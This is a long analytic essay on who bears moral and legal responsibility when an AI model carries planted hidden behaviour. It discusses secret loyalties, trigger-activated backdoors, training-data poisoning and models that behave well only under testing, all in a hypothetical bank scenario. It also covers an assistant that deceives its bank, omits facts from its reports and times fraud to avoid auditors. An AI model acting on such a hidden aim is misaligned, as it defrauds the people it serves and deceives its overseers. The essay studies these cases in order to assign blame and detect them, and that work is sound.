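De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), divide most replies into hard-line and soft-line ones. A hard-liner accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. Harry Frankfurt, for instance, held that the origin of the conditions that lead someone to choose doesn't affect how freely he acts. Michael McKenna's *A Hard-Line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008) takes the four cases in reverse order. McKenna starts with the ordinary Plum and argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether he is responsible. Since Pereboom himself claims that nothing relevant changes between the cases, McKenna concludes that this person should also be undecided about the Plum manipulated with the button.

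John Martin Fischer takes a hard line on Ernie. In *Zygote Argument Remixed* he imagines an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with definite intentions about what he will do 30 years later. Fischer considers those intentions irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. But he takes a softer line on Plum, whom he excuses when the neuroscientists press the button, so one philosopher can consistently give both replies.

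According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), the main worry about the hard line is that many people find it highly implausible that someone like Plum deserves blame. Hard-liners have suggested that people are so ready to blame the neuroscientists that they wrongly let Plum off. De Marco and Cyr test this with the case of Natalie, a gentle woman who wakes up with a murderer's values because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house, and kills her neighbour. If she seems blameless too, the reason can't be that someone else is guilty. Not everyone shares these intuitions, though. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, argues that ordinary people's reactions to cases like Ernie's don't support the zygote argument.

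Soft-liners agree that the manipulated person isn't responsible but deny that ordinary people are in the same position. Many think a person's history makes the difference. Mele compares two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one. Their dean then secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours and, like Ann, would approve of them on reflection. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are alike in every relevant way.

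Ernie is harder to excuse by appeal to his history. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's judgement, but Ernie had no judgement to bypass when Diana created him. Someone who adds a backdoor to a finished AI model does roughly what the brainwashers did to Beth, while a developer that trains in a loyalty from the start is closer to Diana. If a system is excused only when its judgement was bypassed, the altered model would have an excuse that the one trained from the start lacked.

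### Aims that engineers supply

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), apply Mele's views to machines. Sceptics usually pick some capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä grant the roboticists everything. They suppose that robots have emotions and consciousness and can reflect on their own values, and they argue that the robots might still not be responsible:

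1. To be responsible, an agent must be autonomous, so the values it acts on must be authentically its own.
2. A value isn't authentically an agent's own if it is "compelled", meaning that the agent can't shed it and didn't arrange this for itself.
3. A robot must start with some objective that its designers supplied, such as a reward to maximise. Otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, including learn.
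4. The robot can't shed that objective, so the objective is compelled.
5. The robot is therefore not responsible for actions rooted in it.

Learning doesn't make the robot responsible, because the original objective guides what it learns. Even if designers fail to predict its behaviour, as Matthias feared, that behaviour would still come from an aim they chose.

An obvious objection is that people don't choose their genes or their upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters. They describe a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and ends up a peace activist, having been able to shed the values his father gave him. But people probably also have some aims that they didn't choose and can't shed, such as avoiding severe pain. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that an aim can be compelled even if no person put it there, so it is hard to see why these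 human aims don't count as compelled. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that a designed agent can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although how hard it would be to design one depends on which reply to cases like Ernie's is right.

Hakli and Mäkelä don't discuss concealment, but their argument applies whether or not an aim is hidden. If a contractor openly trains an assistant to protect the bank's money, the assistant has an aim it didn't choose and can't get rid of. The same is true if the contractor secretly trains it to favour the contractor. The assistant would be equally excused if a clerk's error had produced the same preference by accident. Whether someone planted an aim can therefore affect whether any human deserves blame for it, but not whether the assistant does.

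Concealment could still matter if the aim is hidden from the system as well as from the bank. An agent can't examine an aim it doesn't know it has. The mercenary could question his father's values because he knew what they were, but an assistant that couldn't detect its own loyalty couldn't question it. It would therefore have a stronger excuse than an assistant with an open aim. An assistant that knew whom it served and lied to the bank about it would have a weaker excuse, at least for anyone who takes the hard line.

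### A switch and a choice of means

These disputes don't arise for the bank's classifier. When an applicant asks for 20,013 dollars instead of 20,000, the amount works like a switch that the contractor controls. The model doesn't consider the contractor's interests and decide to help. Even a hard-liner has no reason to blame it, because the hard line covers only agents that meet the compatibilist's conditions, and a classifier has no desires to endorse and no reasons to respond to.

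A general secret loyalty leaves far more decisions to the system. The disloyal assistant that negotiates with the bank's suppliers decides which supplier to favour and what to leave out of its reports, and it may put off a fraud because an auditor is due. It therefore responds to reasons to some extent, but less than Plum does. Pereboom stipulates that Plum sometimes restrains himself for moral reasons, especially when his selfish ones are weak. An assistant that would abandon a fraud to avoid detection, but never because the fraud would ruin a supplier, lacks that ability, so the case for blaming it is weaker.

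A trigger can also switch on a loyalty. The assistant might deal honestly until a certain phrase appears in a supplier's email, and from then on use all its skill for the contractor. This resembles Plum's position when the neuroscientists press the button, since the contractor decides when the change happens and the assistant then reasons its way to a decision.

The case for blaming the system gets stronger as the contractor leaves more of the choices to it, but that doesn't make the contractor any less guilty. The contractor also can't easily escape blame by treating itself and the assistant as one joint agent that did wrong. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argued that such combinations of humans and machines could not be morally responsible either.

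The contractor would also be badly placed to blame the assistant, even if the assistant deserved it. De Marco and Cyr discuss an argument by the philosopher Patrick Todd, who imagines a God designing a deterministic universe in the knowledge that Ernie will murder Jones. It would be very odd for this God to blame Ernie, and Todd takes that as evidence that Ernie isn't blameworthy. Some critics think it would be odd because God had a hand in the murder and so has no standing to complain about it. If they are right, the bank might be entitled to blame a sufficiently capable assistant, while the contractor that planted its loyalty would not be.

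### Whom people blame

Ordinary people may blame a machine regardless of what philosophers conclude. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two online experiments in the United States about decisions to release defendants on bail. They used 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, and the risk scores that a program called COMPAS had given the defendants. In the first, 200 participants read about a judge who followed the advice of either an AI program or another human judge. In the second experiment, 194 participants read about an AI program or a human judge that decided alone.

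Each participant saw eight cases, four with a human and four with an AI, and learned whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about the adviser or decision-maker, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The figures below are estimates of how much more strongly they agreed when the statement was about a human.

| Statement | Adviser | Decision-maker |
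|---|---|---|
| Has the authority | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the necessary skills | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Has the task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should ensure a good outcome | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Caused the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deserves praise | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Deserves blame | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Participants clearly thought the humans had more authority and skill. But the differences between human and machine were small and not statistically significant in either experiment when participants judged who caused the outcome, deserved blame or owed compensation. This doesn't prove that people judge the two identically, and the participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. They also weren't eager to blame anyone, since blame and compensation drew the least agreement.

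A bigger limitation here is that the experiments left out the program's maker. Participants compared a machine with a human doing the same job, and nobody asked them about the company that built the machine. The experiments on causality described earlier did include a developer, but never one that wanted the harm. Neither set tested hidden functionality directly, so neither can show how much blame would shift from a machine to its maker once people learned that an aim had been planted in the machine.

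The psychology behind these results suggests that a well-hidden backdoor might draw blame towards the model, because it hides the only party who intended the harm. Lima and colleagues draw on a theory by Bertram Malle and others in which people first ask whether someone caused a harm and then whether they meant to. Blame for an intentional harm depends on the person's reasons, while blame for an unintentional one depends on whether the person should and could have prevented it. Lima and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people look for somebody who intended a harm and, if they can't find anyone, attribute intentions to something else. Researchers could test the prediction about backdoors by showing all participants the same refused loan and telling half of them that an engineer had planted the refusal.

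How a company describes its product may also affect how much people blame the product. In an experiment that Lima and colleagues cite, participants blamed robots about as much as humans when the researchers described the robots as autonomous and as the main cause of the harm. A contractor that wants to avoid blame for its assistant has a reason to advertise the assistant's independence.

Whether such findings show who is really responsible depends on what makes an agent responsible, and Oimann and Tollon trace a disagreement about this through the literature. Some philosophers think facts about an agent, such as its control and knowledge, settle whether it is responsible, and that people's reactions are at best a guide to those facts. If most people began to blame small children as they blame adults, the children would not become responsible. Others think responsibility consists in the practice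 of holding one another responsible, so evidence that people blame robots is more troublesome for them.

Even philosophers who give reactions this central role usually require a reaction to fit its object. Oimann and Tollon describe someone who mistakes a piece of wood in the water for a snake. Her fear is reasonable given what she believes, but it doesn't fit the wood. A customer who resents the bank's model because she doesn't know about the contractor's backdoor may be making a similar mistake.

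### Shields and ships

A guilty developer can benefit when people mistakenly blame the system. Lima and colleagues warn that if people hold AI systems responsible, designers and users may use the systems to avoid punishment they deserve, and designers may obscure their own role by blaming the algorithm. They conclude that people should hold an AI system responsible only alongside the humans involved.

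Developers could escape blame more easily if their systems give a reason after each decision. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) start from T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons on which she acted. A system that appears to give its reasons therefore seems open to blame, which draws attention away from its developers. The explanations can also make the people affected feel that they have more control than they do. For example, if the contractor's model refuses a loan because of a planted rule but tells the applicant that her savings are too low, she may blame the model or herself. The contractor controls what the explanation contains, so it can keep her from suspecting anyone else.

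These are arguments for keeping blame on people, but sometimes there is nobody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes that the law could treat some AI agents as persons for limited purposes, as it already does companies. The paper describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI agent could be sued and penalized without getting a vote and without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious. Its example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If that agent then does harm, a search for a responsible human will fail.

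Their precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself because ships can do enormous damage and their owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. The court can arrest the ship, and if the owners don't come forward to defend it and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

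The proposal avoids the puzzle about Plum and Ernie, because people can sell a ship without believing it is at fault. For the same reason, it can't assign the blame that a planted fraud calls for. It also works only if the agent has something worth taking, and Lima and colleagues point out that current AI systems have no assets from which to compensate anyone. An agent that pays for its own servers would have some, but the bank's classifier has none, and nobody would want to buy it once its backdoor became public.

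In the bank's case there is also a contractor to sue, so making the model a defendant would add little. It might help the contractor, which could set up its assistant as a separate legal person with hardly any money and leave it liable for the fraud. Limited personhood is more attractive when nobody can identify who planted the agent's aim and its developer no longer exists. To prevent humans from using it to escape liability, the law would have to hold the agent liable in addition to any human whom investigators find later.

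## Dividing responsibility among the planter, the firm, the deployer and the user

A planted fraud often involves several parties. One person planted the behaviour, a firm employed that person, a bank used the model and a loan officer sent out the letters. English and American courts have developed four doctrines that help divide responsibility among such parties, although the details vary and other countries have their own rules.

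### Four versions of the same refusal

The nurse from the housing estate, who is 2,000 dollars out of pocket, can be the victim each time. In every version the refusals send customers to the high-interest lender, and only the history differs:

- The contractor's directors made a deal with the lender and told their engineers to build in the refusals.
- One engineer took a bribe from the lender and falsified the loan records without telling anyone.
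- Someone working for the lender slipped false records into a dataset that the contractor bought from a supplier.
- The directors ordered the refusals, and the bank's manager suspected it. She had watched the model refuse good customers from the estate month after month, and a former employee of the contractor had written to warn her, but she decided not to ask.

### Acting through someone who doesn't know

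If one person gets another to carry out a crime unknowingly, the first person is the one who committed it. Lawyers call the second person an innocent agent. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press gives the example of a letter bomb: the postman delivers it, but the sender is as guilty as if he had delivered it himself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* recounts the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. His wife was innocent, and the court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

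The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the body that proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, recommended putting the doctrine into a statute. As the American Office of Justice Programs summarises the proposal, a person D would be guilty as the principal offender if:

1. D intentionally caused another person, P, to do the act that the offence forbids; and
2. P did not commit the offence, because P was under ten, had a defence of insanity or lacked the state of mind that the offence requires.

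The loan officer who sends the nurse her refusal is an innocent agent, like the postman. That doctrine is hardly necessary for the model itself, since the law treats it as a tool, and someone who sets a trap is responsible for what the trap does. If the directors ordered the refusals, they committed the fraud, and any engineer who prepared the data without knowing its purpose is an innocent agent. If one engineer took a bribe, he committed the fraud, and his employer is as unwitting as the bank. The outsider who poisoned the dataset is likewise responsible for whatever the contractor and the bank then did in ignorance.

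The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to that country's criminal code, explains that prosecutors need not prove the agent was innocent, despite the doctrine's name. If the bank's manager had suspicions, a prosecutor who could prove the directors' part would not also have to establish what she knew.

The doctrine covers only people who meant the act to happen, so it doesn't cover a contractor that was merely careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* shows how much this leaves out by working through five scenarios in which an AI agent commits a crime with the help of people it hires online. For each, it considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired human would be liable. Of the 20 answers, only one is a clear yes, for a user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. None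 of the scenarios includes a developer that wanted the crime. A developer that planted the criminal behavior in the system would be in the same position as the criminal user, so this is one of the easier cases for criminal law once somebody can prove it.

### When a later wrong displaces an earlier one

Careless people often defend themselves by blaming someone who behaved worse, and this defence sometimes succeeds in law. If someone else deliberately does wrong after the careless act, the wrongdoing may break the chain of causation between the carelessness and the harm. Lawyers call this a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. The defence usually fails, however, if the careless person had a duty to guard against that kind of wrong. In the English case of Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator left his customer's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took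 her jewellery. The decorator had to pay because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

The phrase "chain of causation" is a little misleading, because the careless act is still a cause in the ordinary sense. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) recommend counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The decision to refuse the nurse depended on the false records, the contractor that trained the model on them and the bank that used it, so all three are causes. The doctrine of the intervening act determines which of them should carry liability.

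The decorator's case closely resembles that of the contractor with the bribed engineer. Developers restrict who may alter training records partly to stop dishonest staff. If the contractor let one engineer change thousands of entries without review, it can't use his dishonesty as an excuse.

If an outsider planted false records in a dataset in March and the contractor bought it in June without checking it, the contractor can't argue that the outsider's act intervened between its carelessness and the harm, because the outsider acted first. The contractor could make that argument if it had first set up a system that accepted new records from anyone, and the outsider later took advantage of it. The argument would probably still fail, since poisoning is a well-known attack and one purpose of checking data is to prevent it.

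How much checking the contractor owed depends on the test for negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites the English *Bolam* rule, under which a professional is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts and that withstands logical scrutiny. It also mentions a formula that some scholars use to define negligence, P × L > B, where P is usually read as the probability of the harm, L as the size of the loss and B as the burden of the precaution that would have prevented it. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has poisoned the dataset, and the losses would be $5 million, then P × L is $5,000. By this formula, the contractor is negligent if it skips an effective check costing $3,000, but not if the only effective check costs $50,000. However, nobody has a reliable figure for P when the attack is designed to leave no trace.

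The paper applies the doctrine mainly to jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety restrictions. A developer that blames a jailbreaker would have to identify the user, show that he jailbroke the model, and possibly show that its own safeguards were sufficient. The paper argues that it would be unconscionable to let a developer with weak safeguards rely on the defence, and would limit it to sophisticated attacks. The same approach would suit hidden functionality. If an intruder altered a contractor's model on the bank's computers after delivery, that contractor has a much better defence than one that never looked at its data.

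Directors who ordered the plant can't use the doctrine. They wanted the bank to use the model and refuse these customers, so when it did, nothing intervened between their plan and its result. This is true even if the bank should have tested the model more thoroughly, or if its manager suspected the truth and carried on anyway.

### What the bank should have known

In three of the versions, the bank's manager doesn't know about the plant. Philosophers disagree about when such ignorance is culpable, and Goetze (2022) contrasts two of their views in *Mind the Gap*. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are culpably ignorant only if their ignorance results from an earlier act they knew was wrong. George Sher thinks people can be culpable without ever having been aware of acting wrongly, if their ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are.

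Suppose it never occurred to the manager to ask where the contractor's data came from. Zimmerman would excuse her, while Sher might blame her if the oversight reflected how little she cares about such things. If she thought of asking and knew she should, but skipped it to meet a deadline, both would hold her responsible. On Zimmerman's view, people who never think about risks are less blameworthy than people who think about them and give in to pressure. That seems odd for a profession whose members are supposed to think about risks.

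In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, the responsible-AI consultant Alexandra Frye argues that companies can no longer plead ignorance of what their models do. She borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance (what people know they don't know) and opaque ignorance (what they can't yet imagine). Companies know they can't reliably explain a black-box model's individual decisions, so in her view they have a duty to anticipate trouble and watch for it. Her examples include Air Canada, which lost a case after denying liability for false information its chatbot gave a passenger.

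Banks now know that their models may contain functions they don't know about, so Frye's argument applies to them. But a duty to look makes a difference only if looking would have helped. If the contractor used one of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, a manager who didn't inspect the weights was careless, but an inspection would not have found the backdoor. Falsified records are different, because the bank could have checked the model's refusals against its own repayment records.

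The manager who suspected the truth is in a worse position. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes wilful blindness as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. American prosecutors can use it to establish a defendant's state of mind, so a manager who deliberately avoided finding out may be no better off than one who knew. Being too busy or too trusting to find out isn't wilful blindness.

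Warnings matter more when they are specific. A jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, even though prosecutors argued that its executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, and there had been about 30 earlier incidents. The state's supreme court later held that she could be guilty of murder only if she was aware that she was endangering someone's life. Months of strange refusals and a letter from a former employee are more like Knoller's 30 incidents than a general awareness that AI models can contain backdoors. They would not by themselves make the manager a criminal, but they make it hard for her to say she had no reason to look for a backdoor.

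Suspicion still doesn't make her a party to the directors' fraud. The Law Commission discusses a shop assistant who sells a customer a baseball bat, believing he will probably use it to attack someone. Under the law as it stood in 2007, the assistant seemed to be guilty of the assault. The Commission thought this was wrong because it ignored "parity of culpability", since the customer intended the attack and the assistant didn't. It wanted the assistant convicted of a lesser offence. English courts have since moved in the same direction. According to the Oxford summary, which cites *Jogee*, an accomplice must intend the other person to commit the crime. *Jogee* rejected an older test in 2016, which was whether the accomplice foresaw the crime as possible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* still relies on that test in places, so it probably overstates how easily people could become accomplices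 to an AI agent's crimes.

American law is similar. Prosecutors charged FedEx with drug offences for continuing to deliver for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. They gave no reason, although the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove the company intended the drugs to be distributed illegally. The executives of Backpage, a classified advertising website, fared worse. Their staff had edited advertisements for prostitution and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators. The bank's manager resembles FedEx as long as she merely keeps using the model, but she begins to resemble Backpage if she rewords refusal letters so that customers on the estate won't notice the pattern.

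### The firm and its employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for wrongs its staff commit even if it did nothing wrong itself. The leading English decision on disloyal insiders is the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain, bore a grudge over a disciplinary warning. In November 2013 the company gave him the payroll data of its entire workforce to pass to its external auditors. He kept a copy, posted it on a public file-sharing site and sent it anonymously to three newspapers. He went to prison, and some of the affected employees sued Morrisons.

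Two lower courts held the company liable for what Skelton did, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employer is liable only if the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that it can fairly be regarded as done in the ordinary course of his employment. Giving the employee the opportunity to commit the wrong isn't enough. It also matters a great deal whether the employee was acting on his employer's business or for himself, and Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta.

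Like Skelton, the bribed engineer had privileged access to data and acted for his own reasons. *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers 12KBW, describes Skelton as a "super user" with access to colleagues' bank details and salaries, and an engineer who handles training data has similar privileges. But nobody at Morrisons had asked Skelton to publish anything, whereas the contractor employed the engineer to prepare loan records and train the model, and he did the harm by doing that job dishonestly. English courts have held firms liable for frauds like this for more than a century. In Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co (1912), a solicitors' firm was held liable for a clerk who tricked a client into signing over her property, although only the clerk profited. A court could reasonably decide either way on the contractor's liability for the engineer,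 but the contractor shouldn't assume that *Morrisons* would protect it.

Even if it did, the nurse could argue that the contractor was itself careless in giving one person unsupervised control of the data. The employees' claim against Morrisons on that basis failed at trial.

Vicarious liability makes the firm pay, but it doesn't make it criminally liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains that, for crimes that require a guilty mind, English law has traditionally looked to the few senior people who represent a company's "controlling mind and will". If the directors ordered the refusals, their intention counts as the contractor's, but a junior engineer's intention does not. The paper favours an Australian approach called "systems intentionality", which infers a company's state of mind from its policies and the way it works. A contractor that never tested its models or reviewed its data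 could then be reckless even if no single director was. This would need a change in the law, but it would suit the case of the bribed engineer well, because his directors might honestly say that none of them had thought about the risk.

### xAI's "unauthorized modification"

Grok's remarks about South Africa show how a company can blame an insider for what its AI says. In a May 2025 statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, and that the change violated its "internal policies and core values". It said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". Besides publishing the prompts, xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

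The statement gave no name or motive and didn't explain how the change got past the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. When a journalist asked Grok whether the culprit was Musk, it replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern", but a chatbot can't tell who edited its prompt.

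If the statement was entirely true, xAI's leaders did not order the change. That would make them less culpable, because deliberately feeding the public political messages is much worse than failing to stop someone else from doing it.

Even if an employee got round the review process for prompts, that would not clear xAI of carelessness, because the process exists to stop people from making changes on their own. xAI had also had a recent warning in February, when Grok was instructed to shield Musk and Trump from criticism. According to Fortune (2025), Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made that change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". So by May the company had known for about three months that one person could rewrite Grok's instructions, and it was only then promising to make that impossible. Perhaps it had tightened its review after February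 and somebody found a way round it, but its statement didn't say so.

The statement also might not protect the company under a test like the one in *Morrisons*, where the employer was not liable because Skelton was pursuing a vendetta. Babuschkin said that the employee in February thought the change would help, which suggests the employee was acting on the company's business, however badly. xAI gave no motive for the May incident. The comparison is only an illustration, since xAI is an American company and the episode caused little harm that anyone could sue over.

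Outsiders also couldn't check whether the change was unauthorized, because the company was the only source for that claim. Newsday reported that the explanation came nearly two days after the change. Publishing the prompts didn't reveal who had written this instruction. A company could issue the same statement if it had invented the rogue employee, but only an honest company would have something to lose by leaving out the evidence.

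### Many hands and the nearest pair

The four doctrines work best when few parties are involved. Real AI systems involve data suppliers, labelling firms, several teams of engineers, managers, testers and buyers, and it can be very hard to tell who contributed what. Political theorists and lawyers call this the problem of many hands, a phrase that *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) traces to Dennis Thompson's work of 1980. The paper adds that companies may not know who made the components they receive. If the contractor's supplier bought its loan records from three smaller firms, the contractor may not know where the false ones came from.

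Goetze describes how responsibility becomes diluted when teams make every decision and no individual's contribution stands out. A planter can benefit from this without arranging it. For example, the planter may be one of eleven people who worked on the training file, the other ten of whom had good reasons to.

When nobody can tell how much each party contributed to a harm, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish made this point in 2019 and called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. Custers and colleagues cite her work for one of their four kinds of liability gap, in which the law holds the wrong person liable. Porter and colleagues consider it scapegoating to hold someone solely responsible just because she was the nearest human cause, and note that researchers have documented this worry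 in driving, defence and healthcare.

Just Security describes a case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" against the company and charged the backup driver instead. She bore some blame because investigators found that a streaming device had distracted her, but she was the only person charged, even though other people had designed the system she was part of.

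In the bank's case, the loan officer is the only person the nurse meets, so the officer is likely to get the complaint. She can't see the contractor's data or change the model, and her employer may have told her not to overrule it. It would be unjust to hold her responsible for the refusals, but she may still have a smaller duty. Custers and colleagues distinguish a responsibility to identify a problem from a responsibility to solve it. If the loan officer notices that the model keeps refusing people who have always repaid, she ought to tell her manager. Once she has, the manager can no longer blame her for what happens next.

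Custers and colleagues also suggest shifting the burden of proof. The law might presume everyone involved in a system to be liable unless they can show that they owed no duty of care, with shares that reflect how much each could do. The nurse could then be compensated without first having to find the guilty party. But a hidden wrongdoer would pay only a share. If six firms split her 2,000 dollars equally, each would pay about 333 dollars, which might be too little to deter the one that planted the refusals. Such a scheme would need a way for the innocent firms to recover their money if the guilty one were later identified.

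### Paying without fault

Strict liability makes someone pay whether or not they were at fault. One form is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. Strict liability can also apply to whoever makes or uses something dangerous. A strictly liable contractor would owe the nurse her 2,000 dollars even if it had reviewed its data carefully and passed an audit.

Custers and colleagues give three grounds for responsibility: fault, the ability to prevent harm, and benefit. Strict liability rests mainly on the ability to prevent harm and partly on benefit. The contractor is better able than the nurse to keep poisoned data out of its models, and it earned the fee. The bank saved on staff by letting a model decide. The nurse had no say in how the model was made and gained nothing.

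Hidden functionality is another reason for strict liability. Under a fault-based rule, the nurse must show what somebody at the contractor knew or neglected, but the contractor holds nearly all of the evidence. A firm that conceals its actions well is therefore more likely to avoid paying damages. Strict liability removes that advantage because the firm must pay whether its directors, its engineer or a stranger caused the refusals. The European Union's new product liability rules partly address the problem by easing the claimant's burden of proof.

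The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful work. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that even their own milder proposals might discourage innovation. A small contractor that could be ruined because a stranger falsified records might reasonably decide not to build loan models. The objection is strongest where the firm could have done nothing, because the threat of liability can't make a firm detect a well-made backdoor if nobody can detect one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* supports strict liability for developers whose systems pose risks to society as a whole, but it acknowledges that people still jailbreak AI systems after more than twenty years of research into preventing it.

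This is a serious objection, but firms can do more than inspect the finished model. They can choose where they buy data, limit who may alter it, keep records and take out insurance. Strict liability gives them a reason to do these things when a court would struggle to say how much care was enough. It might well drive some small contractors out of the business. But if contractors who can't afford insurance against fraud in their own models aren't held liable, people like the nurse bear the cost, and they are even less able to afford it.

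The case for strict liability is much weaker in criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability offences, comparing AI agents that escape their developers' control to chemicals that leak into waterways. But a criminal conviction expresses blame, which a contractor doesn't deserve if it took every reasonable precaution against a poisoner. Having to compensate the victims is a much lighter burden.

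Another of the paper's comparisons, with the keepers of animals, suggests that liability should not depend on known bad behaviour. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dog may be strictly liable if the dog had dangerous habits that the keeper knew about. A model with a backdoor shows no such habits until its trigger appears, so a similar rule for AI would not cover the first harm the backdoor caused.

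### Who answers in each version

Responsibility includes more than blame and compensation. Frye reports business ethicist Daryl Koehn's view that even when a harm was unforeseeable, a company still has a duty to put things right quickly, be open about what happened and prevent it from happening again. Goetze similarly argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm, because of their special connection to those systems. In the bank's case, repair means withdrawing the faulty model, correcting the records of everyone it wrongly refused and telling them why. The bank always has part of this duty because it holds the records and knows whom to contact.

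| How the refusals got there | Who is blameworthy | Who owes compensation | Who must repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's directors ordered them | The directors, the lender and any engineer who knew | The contractor, its directors and the lender | The contractor replaces the model; the bank corrects its records and tells customers |
| An engineer took a bribe | The engineer and the lender; his managers too if they left the data unguarded | The engineer and the lender; the contractor if it was careless or the wrong was closely connected with his job, and in any case under strict liability | The contractor replaces the model and restricts access to its data; the bank corrects its records and tells customers |
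| An outsider poisoned the data | The outsider and the lender; the contractor's managers too if they skipped reasonable checks | The outsider and the lender; the contractor if it was careless, and in any case under strict liability | The contractor retrains the model and warns its supplier; the bank corrects its records and tells customers |
| The directors ordered them and the bank looked away | The directors, the lender and any engineer who knew; also the bank's manager, though less than those who planned the fraud | The contractor, its directors, the lender and the bank | The bank should have stopped using the model once it had good reason for suspicion, and must correct its records and tell customers; the contractor replaces the model |

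## Telling a deliberate plant from an accident

Before anyone can blame the directors, the engineer or the outsider, somebody has to find out that the refusals were deliberate. The bank's manager knows only that the model keeps turning down customers from one estate who have always repaid their loans, which a spreadsheet error could explain as well as a bribe. Since the weights can be identical either way, she has to infer intent from the pattern of refusals, who gained by it and whatever people at the contractor wrote down.

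### Signs of design

Suspicion often begins with a condition that seems too specific to have arisen by chance. A model that refuses too many self-employed applicants could easily have learned this from past lending. A model that refuses people from one estate only when the amount they request ends in 13 is harder to explain, because the last two digits of a loan have nothing to do with whether the borrower will repay it. But if an auditor checks 5,000 combinations of district and amount, a few will look odd by luck, so the auditor should test those again on fresh applications before drawing conclusions.

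A pattern that benefits an identifiable party is also suspicious, although almost any pattern of lending decisions benefits somebody. When a bank refuses a whole district, every other lender there gains customers. The benefit is better evidence of a deliberate plant if it closely fits the beneficiary's interests. For example, if the model refuses only the reliable payers on the estate and approves the bad risks, the high-interest lender gets exactly the customers it would have chosen. It also matters whether that lender could have gained access to the model or its data. Even if it could, models can favour someone without anyone planning it, as the laboratory models did with a fictional chief executive. A rival could also plant a pattern to incriminate the lender.

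Good behaviour during testing and bad behaviour afterwards is stronger evidence of a deliberate plant, at least in conventional software. Accidental faults don't usually depend on whether the software is being tested, and a programmer has to write code to recognise the test.

Internal records are the most direct evidence of intent. An email, a payment or a log of who edited which loan records can identify a person and show what they meant to do. But the suspect usually holds this evidence and can delete it.

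### A worked example

The manager can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to work out how much a suspicious pattern should change their mind. All the figures here are illustrative, since nobody knows how often people plant harmful behaviour in AI models.

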